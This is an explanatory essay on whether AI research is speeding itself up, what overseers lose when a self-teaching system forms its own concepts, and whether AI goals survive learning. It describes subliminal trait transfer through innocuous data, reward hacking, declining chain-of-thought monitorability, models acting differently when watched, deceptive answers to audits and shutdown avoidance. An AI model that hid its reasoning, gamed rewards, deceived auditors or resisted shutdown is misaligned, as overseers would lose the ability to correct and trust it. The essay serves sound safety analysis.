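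The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. With that estimate and the same growth in inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. If research inputs have been growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

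### Where the loop could break

A loop's elasticity may start above 1 and fall below it when some input runs short. People argue most about computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If a laboratory has enough computing power for only ten large experiments a month, a million brilliant AI researchers can choose those experiments very carefully, but they can't run more of them.

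How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its measure is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If *σ* is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, scarce computing power eventually limits progress however much thinking there is. An explosion from software alone would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers would already have been enough to cause an explosion.

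Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two reasonable models. When they measured computing power in raw operations, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, because operations had become much cheaper relative to wages and firms had shifted their spending towards them. But the largest AI models had also grown, so an experiment close to the size of those models had become more expensive relative to wages. When they counted such experiments instead of operations, they estimated *σ* at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, more thinking would add nothing without more experiments.

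The data aren't enough to show which of these models is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. How much computing power limits progress also depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. An AI that made better predictions from small experiments would loosen that limit.

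Computing power could also run short in training. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large models, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might discover them but benefit little.

Data may run out too. Some researchers think most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text and better practice tasks. Developers may gain from filtering only once, while AI systems could perhaps help design practice tasks indefinitely.

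Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, particularly in work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. The loop might also be strong only for skills like these. AI could then keep getting better at optimising algorithms and proving theorems while improving much less at work that is harder to check, such as running a business.

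Some feedback loops could relieve the shortages. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. This relief could be slow, because building power stations and chip factories takes much longer than changing software.

### Measurements inside one company

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published some of Anthropic's internal data. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, compared with a few percent before early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

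Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much researchers' total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. Code is only part of research, and people produce more of it when it takes less effort. But if the new code is about as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than double researchers' total output in every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree.

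The fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff compared working with the model Mythos Preview to working without any AI. Taken literally, it means AI was as useful as having everyone do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very unlikely. Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

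Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is very rapid progress, but AI should do best on tasks like this one, where the goal and the checks are fixed in advance. A 52-fold speedup on this test also doesn't make the company's research 52 times faster.

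Another test concerned judgement. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, then compared the model's answer with what the person did. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. The result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than people do, because the researchers had picked moments when people chose badly. The improvement between models is more informative, although a judge from the same family of models might share their preferences.

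### Has progress sped up overall?

Better tools don't necessarily make a whole company faster, so METR looked at the models' progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

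Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others are. Anthropic might also really be pulling ahead, as Yudkowsky's side of the debate would predict, but the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

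The estimate also depends on internal models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying trend. That explanation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

A trend can speed up for reasons other than AI. According to Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, the best score on it had already started to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. That coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason before answering, using a new reinforcement learning method developed by people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the latest acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about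 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's public account was also more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

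### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra is a colleague of METR's assessors but didn't take part in their work.

Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose that each contributed half of past progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithmic progress has to triple, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress speeding up by two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Her range for labour is therefore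 four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, which fits. But this is the same sort of evidence as the fourfold figure and is probably wrong in the same direction. It also doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold of 15% per index point. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would just about meet that threshold, but the internal models of late 2026 presumably score well above Opus 4.8, so the gain per point would be smaller.

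Cotra thinks that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, a tenfold gain in labour produces only a threefold gain in algorithmic progress and a twofold gain overall. For the acceleration to continue, each new generation of models has to produce another large gain in labour. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

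### Improving together and improving alone

The pace of progress can double without the acceleration being self-sustaining. The definition holds outside inputs fixed, whereas AI companies have been adding staff and chips rapidly. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped getting more useful, progress would jump to a higher rate, then gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. For a year or so, this might look much like the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

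Self-sustaining acceleration does not require AI to work alone. The definition holds human labour constant, not at zero, so a fixed group of people could in principle make faster and faster progress with the help of improving AI. But a laboratory could replace all its researchers with AI and still see progress slow, if the elasticities added up to less than 1.

At Anthropic in mid-2026, people still chose the goals, decided which results to trust and recognised when an approach had failed. Favaro and Clark argue that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to do this well, because choosing directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work and people could spend all their time on it. But the work left to people would limit the speedup. If that was originally 5% of the total and AI does the rest instantly, the same people can complete 20 times as many projects, and further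 improving the AI's part won't raise that number. To complete more, the AI has to take over some of the remaining 5%, or people have to do it faster, perhaps by checking less.

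## What overseers lose when a system forms its own beliefs and reasoning

People who oversee a self-teaching system can speed up its work by checking less, but the cost depends on which checks they give up. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight by when it happens: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. At each stage, overseers draw on some of five powers:

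- choosing the data that the system learns from
- choosing what training rewards
- reading the system's reasoning
- knowing what the system believes
- testing the version that people will use

Imagine an AI system that runs a laboratory to find better solid electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside some batteries. It chooses a recipe, robots bake the ingredients into a pellet, instruments test the pellet, and the system trains on the results. After several thousand pellets, its predictions rely heavily on a quantity, *q*, that it calculates from the recipe and the furnace record. *q* is a good guide to which pellets will crack, but it matches nothing in chemistry textbooks, and no person has the concept.

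### Choosing the training data

In ordinary training, developers can leave out material they don't want a model to learn from, and read samples of the rest. The laboratory system produces most of its own data. Its overseers can still read the records, but the system decides which recipes to try. If it avoids recipes with a low *q*, it will collect almost no evidence about where *q* is wrong.

Data can also carry something that no reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

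1. A "teacher" model gets an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which is the same model without the instruction, trains on the lists that remain (10,000 of them in Nief and colleagues' version).
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

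The student sometimes answers "cat", although it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a smaller open model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the internal values it computes before producing output, in a fairly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it love cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift while the teacher was writing, students picked up almost none of the trait. Different models represent cats by different directions, so numbers from one model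 shouldn't push another towards cats.

Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer unless teacher and student shared a base model, the pretrained model that both start from. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same limit for a skill. A teacher that had been trained to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student from the same base model got 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, or 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. A student from another base model scored 9.5% after the training, compared with 9.8% without it.

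In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that sharing a base model matters a great deal but isn't necessary. They trained small models thousands of times and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs where the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
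|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when training adjusted all the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually weakened or disappeared when the opening instruction in the test differed from the one in training. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with its training instruction, but in only 13% with no instruction. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they adjusted all the weights, though their model had only 160 million.

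A self-teaching system usually meets the base-model condition, since it learns from its own outputs or those of a near-copy. This could make an existing trait hard to filter out, though it wouldn't add a new one. Suppose the laboratory's overseers notice one version leaving failed pellets out of its reports. They delete every misleading report, then train a new version from the base model on the old version's remaining notes. If habits transfer the way preferences do, the new version could still learn from those notes to leave out failed pellets. Having the new version write its own training text, as in On-Policy Self-Training, may not help, because Tang and colleagues found that preferences also transfer when the teacher only supplies next-token probabilities for the student's text.

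Overseers can reduce this risk by controlling where the data come from. Instrument readings don't depend on the model's weights, and notes written by a different base model should carry its traits much less strongly. But the system would still choose which pellets to measure. The overseers could reserve 5% of the laboratory's time for testing recipes picked at random, which would show them some of what the system had been avoiding.

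### Choosing what is rewarded

People keep control of what counts as success if they write the checker, however strangely the system reaches its answers. They begin to lose that control when the checker is slow. It may take months of charging and discharging to find out whether an electrolyte lasts, but the system can calculate *q* in seconds. A system that sets its own intermediate goals would therefore have good reason to practise finding recipes with a high *q*, even though nobody chose *q* as the goal. If *q* is correlated with durability only among the recipes tried so far, the system may find recipes that score highly for some other reason, which would be reward hacking on a measure that no person understands.

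The overseers might reply that they can check the system's products without sharing its reasoning. They can build the batteries, charge them a thousand times and see which survive. This is a strong reply, and the same kind of checking lets people trust a very strange proof once Lean has accepted it.

Testing the system's outputs works less well for rare or slow failures. If one battery in 10,000 catches fire, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 1,000 batteries will include no fires, and a one-year trial can't show what happens in the tenth year. People also test only for faults they have thought of, so they might confirm that a pellet conducts very well and miss that it gives off a poisonous gas when wet. Some outputs, such as advice to abandon a whole family of materials, may be impossible to test without doing the work the advice was meant to avoid.

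Checking results is also a weak way to detect misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. AISI has caught models cheating in capability tests and treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

### Reading the reasoning

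A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so its chain of thought is part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check the text for an intent to misbehave.

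*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The model must need that reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read it, and it must match the computation behind the answer. A monitor that reads it must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than a monitor that sees only actions.

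Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and call a model monitorable if an outside monitor can detect its errors or misconduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. If the laboratory system writes "skip the crack test, it only slows us down", a monitor can detect the misconduct even if the sentence poorly describes the computation. Forty pages about *q* could be faithful without helping the monitor detect anything.

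*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows how researchers measure faithfulness and monitorability. To test faithfulness, they show a second model a question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then ask it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. If the reasoning makes these predictions more accurate, it contains information about how the first model reaches its answers.

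Researchers test monitorability by changing something that affects the model's answer and checking whether a monitor can detect the influence from the reasoning alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of affected cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

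A model's reasoning starts out readable because the model learned to write from human text, but rewarding only the final result does nothing to keep that reasoning readable or faithful. R1-Zero's training rule gives every token in a successful attempt the same score, whether it belongs to a clear sentence or a private abbreviation. The laboratory system might start writing "412 soft-blue, bake", where "soft-blue" means a high *q*, and training would reinforce this as long as the pellets turned out well.

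Davies and Bearman warn that penalising reasoning that looks bad puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Overseers may therefore have to leave the content of the reasoning out of the reward and accept some drift. A reward for style alone, like the one that kept R1 to a single language, seems less risky. The study of efficient reasoning found that training for shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce faithfulness or monitorability.

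### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale it studied. But in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to OpenAI's report on the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, even though its reasoning was still legible.

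One reason may be that models need written reasoning less. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without it has doubled roughly every year. AISI has since tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that Astra solved problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while no earlier model AISI tested had got beyond problems that take them about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a large jump.

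OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in pretraining and to some architecture changes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence that the ability is correlated with better text prediction, and wants every leading lab to publish its figures. If the link is causal, ordinary progress makes models harder to monitor, even if nobody intends it.

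OpenAI also reported in March 2026 that models could barely control what they wrote in their reasoning, but by November it had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase that control. Self-teaching systems usually rely on both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which tracks these properties for AISI, reports that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

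Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Overseers would then find it harder to confirm that the models were safer.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

A model could also reason without text. In "latent reasoning", it feeds a vector of activations (a list of numbers) back into itself and continues from there. A model that reasons in text instead passes forward the tokens it has chosen, along with whatever it has stored or can recompute from earlier tokens. Each token is a choice from perhaps 100,000 possibilities, so it carries at most about 17 bits of information. The activations behind it might be 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits, though much of that may be redundant.

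Davies and Bearman note that research models already drop text in this way, and that companies may have a competitive incentive to follow because it could be more efficient. No leading commercial model is known to do so. A looped transformer still writes text, but it runs its activations through the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can do more of its reasoning between words. The press has reported that Astra works like this, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

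As long as the laboratory system reasons in text, it may need some word for *q*, even an odd one. An overseer who keeps seeing "soft-blue" can ask about it or compare the pellets it describes. If the system instead passes *q* from step to step as a vector, the overseer has no word to notice. Investigators would also have no written reasoning to examine after an accident, and outside auditors couldn't repeat a developer's tests of faithfulness or monitorability, because those tests all use the text. Written reasoning is already useful for oversight. OpenAI said that its monitoring of written reasoning, if it had been running, would probably have caught the unsanctioned actions its agents took in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

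One reply is that human experts also reason in ways their supervisors can't fully understand. A hospital director can't follow all of a surgeon's judgements, and the surgeon may not be able to explain them. The director relies on the surgeon's results, licensing, and other surgeons who can tell good work from bad.

The laboratory's overseers have the results but no independent colleagues who understand *q*. Copies of the system might understand it, but they would probably share its mistakes. Surgeons also share most of their concepts and needs with their supervisors, and they change slowly enough that ten years of good results are strong evidence about the next year. A system that retrains every night may change too much for its past results to be strong evidence about its future ones.

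### Knowing what the system believes

A system's written reasoning can leave out information that the system uses. Suppose a model predicts very accurately what Alice will say next. Anyone can check its predictions by listening to her. The model may have inferred what Alice is thinking to make those predictions, but nobody can directly check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?", so it is hard to train the model to answer honestly. Paul Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for information like this, which a model has and uses but its overseers have no reliable way to get out.

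In the laboratory, people can check a system's prediction that a pellet will conduct well at 60°C more easily than they can check whether the system has reported all the information it has about how the pellet might fail.

Christiano wants overseers to have all the knowledge contained in a system's computation. A rough test is whether they would change their minds on learning the system's estimate. Suppose they think an electrolyte has a 10% chance of failing within five years, but would raise this to 80% if they learned that the system's internal estimate was 90%. The computation then contains important knowledge that they lack. To meet Christiano's requirement, they would need to have already taken account of whatever justified such an estimate, on every question that matters. People can't do this alone when a system contains far more knowledge than they have, so he looks to AI assistants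 to help them.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu's account of Christiano's plans, describes how overseers might learn what a system knows by training it to answer detailed questions about why it acted as it did. They would audit a random sample of answers very thoroughly and penalise the system heavily for any justification that seems subversive. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees honest answers, but he expects honesty to be the easiest way to earn reward, because a dishonest explanation has to stay consistent under close questioning.

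How well this works depends on how reliably audits detect lies. Suppose a false answer earns the system 1 extra point, overseers audit one answer in 100, and the penalty for a detected lie is 1,000 points. If an audit always detects a lie, the average penalty per lie is 10 points, so the system loses by lying. If an audit detects only one lie in 20, the average penalty is half a point, and the system gains by lying. Overseers can make up for rare audits with a larger penalty, but no penalty helps if audits can't detect the lie at all, which might be the case for false answers about *q*.

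A system could also give false answers without intending to deceive. It might learn to answer questions by translating its own estimates into words, or by predicting what a well-informed person would believe and saying that. Both methods give the same answers to questions where people know the truth, so training on those questions can't distinguish them.

When people are wrong, training favours predicting their beliefs over reporting what the system itself believes. Suppose a faulty sensor shows a cracked pellet as sound, but the system has inferred the crack from the furnace record. The people marking the answers trust the sensor, so they mark the honest answer, "cracked", as wrong and "sound" as right. Better labels would reduce this problem, but people can't provide them for questions they can't answer. As the system's concepts move further from human ones, translating them probably gets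 harder, but predicting human beliefs doesn't necessarily. A model trained on human text also starts with a lot of practice at predicting what people would say.

Interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent, may let overseers find out what a system believes without asking it. Blank and colleagues compared a student model's activations before and after it was trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving model, and found the direction in which the activations had shifted. This didn't require knowing which trait the student had picked up. When they reset the student's activations along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. Adding the shift to the original model made it express the trait, which showed what the direction represented.

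The overseers might find *q* by the same comparison. If they pushed the system's activations along that direction, the recipes would change, but the overseers would have no familiar word for the change. They could then study recipes with high and low *q* until they understood the difference, as scientists have learned many other new concepts. In that case people would know something new about materials, and the loss of oversight would be temporary.

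This gets harder if the system forms new concepts faster than people can learn them, or if a concept doesn't correspond to any simple direction. Zhu lists extracting useful information from a network's internal workings as one of the main open problems in Christiano's plan.

### Testing the version that people will use

A system that keeps learning soon differs from the version that passed its tests. If the overseers approve the laboratory system in January and it starts to rely on *q* in March, nobody has tested the version running in June.

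They could test it again after every update, but thorough tests take time. If the tests take a week and the system updates every night, the newest version to have passed is always about seven updates old. The overseers could instead have the system learn in batches, running a frozen version for a month, training a successor on the results, and switching once the successor passed the tests. That would preserve most of this power, but what the system learned on the first day of the month couldn't affect its work until the next version was ready.

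Repeating the same tests would still not be enough. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence in a system whose learning is open-ended and autonomous. He compares the problem to predicting the future of humanity. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet he is radically uncertain about what people will eventually be like. A system's discoveries give it new options, which cause a distribution shift. January's tests, for example, couldn't include recipes designed to have a high *q*, because nobody knew about *q* then. The system's goals may change as well.

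AISI has also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves when no one is monitoring it.

Byrnes thinks supervising a system while it runs could make a much bigger difference. Some optimists expect people to take part in almost every step, so that they can say what they want whenever a discovery opens up a new option. Byrnes agrees that people were using AI this way in early 2025, but thinks it's a mistake to assume they always will. Once a system can reliably select and build on its own ideas, waiting for a person mostly slows it down. In the laboratory, someone might still approve every recipe, but the approval adds very little if that person can't evaluate *q* and approves each one because the last 500 were fine.

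The overseers could make better use of their time by keeping the January version running alongside the current one and examining the recipes on which the two disagree most. These are likely to be the recipes for which *q* matters. The laboratory could make and test some of them to see which version was right. The comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It would also become less useful as the current version improved, because the two might eventually disagree about almost everything.

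## Whether a system's goals survive its own learning

Overseers could worry less about losing track of a system's ideas if they knew its goals would stay the same. A goal here is the outcome a system's choices tend to bring about across many situations. Researchers call a system aligned if its developers intended that outcome.

Suppose developers trained the laboratory system by rewarding it for pellets that scored well on a conductivity meter. It might have learned to pursue either good conductors or high readings. Both goals lead to the same choices as long as the system can only choose recipes, but they can lead to different choices once it works out how to distort the meter's readings.

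### Why ability might carry over further than good aims

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that learning would tend to separate a system's abilities from its developers' aims. His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), developed the argument, which has four premises:

1. False beliefs lead to failed predictions and failed plans, so experience tends to correct them. It also tends to correct faulty ways of forming beliefs.
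2. The same methods of accurate thinking work on many kinds of problem, so a system that learns them on some problems can use them on others.
3. Many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. If the behaviour earns a good score, nothing corrects a wrong goal.
4. As the system learns, it gains new options, and goals that used to recommend the same actions begin to recommend different ones.

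If all four are true, a system that goes far beyond its training will probably stay competent but may stop doing what its developers wanted. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs, but not at goals the developers didn't intend. For example, if the laboratory system believes that its furnace is 50 degrees hotter than it is, the pellets come out badly and it has to revise the belief. But if its goal is high readings and it disturbs the meter in a way that raises them, no experiment will reveal a mistake, because it got what it was pursuing.

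Soares adds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being shut down. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games, where it learns to let certain characters remove it from play. It also learns to answer moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. When the AI's ability later spreads to new fields, its training against wishful thinking still works, because wishful thinking is a handicap in every field, but its training to accept removal fails, because accepting removal now conflicts with whatever goals it has.

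On this account, an AI system can know perfectly well what people want and still pursue something else. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* states that confusion about what supervisors want isn't the main obstacle.

The third premise depends on nobody noticing the wrong goal. Reality may not correct that goal, but a person who catches the system tampering with the meter can. The argument also assumes that the system pursues its goals consistently enough to resist correction. Someone replying to Soares's post asks why an AI would learn to do that before or around the time it became superhuman at science. Soares mostly asserts this step. He also admits that his view is inconvenient because he expects little further evidence for it before it is too late.

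### The story of Ev

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Pope objects that evolution works too differently from AI training to support conclusions about AI. Byrnes largely agrees, so in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev.

In this comparison, Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to pass on as many genes as possible, including through relatives. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and then leaves. Ev represents a team of programmers, the drives represent the rewards they choose, and a human lifetime of learning represents the training of an AI.

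When Ev returns in 2025, people still like sugar and sex, but they also do a great deal that she never foresaw:

- Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo.
- Some dislike the drives she gave them and change them, for instance by taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger.
- Her drive to explore the surroundings now keeps people indoors playing video games, and her taste for sugar sells ice cream.

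Ev never managed to make people want to spread their genes for its own sake. Byrnes notes that if they did, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. This made little difference in Africa, where Ev ran her tests, because hunger, lust and affection led to roughly the behaviour she wanted. It mattered much more once people could remake their surroundings.

Byrnes adds that a system that keeps learning produces its own distribution shift, since its discoveries create situations that its training never included. He imagines that Ev, the designer of humans in his analogy, had also designed wasps and trees. When those surprised her, the cause was usually something external, such as a colder climate. People surprised her far more, and they caused the surprises themselves by inventing things like ice cream.

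The story shows that careful testing can miss a lot, but not that the surprises must be bad. Ev also has few tools. She can't examine a brain in detail, and she leaves for 100,000 years. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that Ev specified her aims through a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt. Developers can also correct each new model before building the next. Byrnes replies that the danger begins when AI systems can learn in an open-ended and independent way, so good behaviour before then is weak evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

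### Why good aims might carry over further

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have it backwards. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so a system's grasp of human values should stay ahead of its abilities. He gives five reasons:

1. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. It can be a small addition to a large model, and it works without much effort.
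2. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and avoid it. There is no equally simple rule for acting effectively under uncertainty.
3. In mathematics and computing, checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.
4. People have far more trouble getting what they want than telling good outcomes from bad ones.
5. Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

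He adds that people write about their values constantly, so a language model needs almost no extra training to learn about them. Pope makes a similar argument. In Byrnes's example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that learned this preference would have guidance about an ability that neither it nor its teachers yet had.

These reasons are good evidence that a capable AI will understand human values, but weaker evidence that it will act on them, which is the point Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. The gap between understanding and acting is smaller if a program searches for plans and picks the one that a learned model of human values rates highest, because improving the model also improves the program's aims. Millidge considers this part trivial, but says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in systems that also act from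 trained habit. He also warns that a strong planner may find plans that a weaker reward model wrongly rates highly. This would be reward hacking, and a self-teaching system could become more prone to it if its planning improved faster than its reward model.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute the human example itself. As Byrnes summarises them, people have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may settle other planets. By these measures, evolution's aims survived fairly well, even though hardly anyone pursues them deliberately.

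Whether a system's goals seem to have survived its learning can depend on when one checks. In most countries, women now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each that keep a population steady. If the figure were 1.5 everywhere, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, and after ten generations about 3% of the population would remain. This isn't a forecast, since birth rates could easily recover, but a designer who wanted humans to reproduce might reach opposite conclusions about their success in 1950 and 2300.

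Whether a system's goals survive also depends on what the designer wanted. Byrnes asks how Ev would feel if people replaced their DNA with a synthetic molecule that couldn't get cancer. She might be delighted or horrified, because her aim in Africa didn't need to cover this case. Human developers may find their own aims just as incomplete.

### Whether people stay in the loop

The two sides are partly imagining different systems. If a person works alongside an AI and reviews each new idea, Millidge's claim that people judge well matters a lot, because the system's good aims need to last only until the next conversation. But if the AI learns by itself for months, its aims have to survive every change in its ideas.

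Byrnes expects AI systems to work increasingly without review, and he considers three ways this might still go well. In one, developers confine a system's inventiveness to a technical problem, such as designing a protein, so that it never reconsiders its goals. Soares doubts this is possible, because he thinks hard research requires reflecting on one's own thinking, and such reflection would extend to one's goals. Byrnes thinks the question is open and depends on the details of the system.

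Developers might also use their access to a network's internal workings to make the intended goal explicit, which Ev couldn't do. But they would have to state the goal in the system's current concepts, and those would keep changing.

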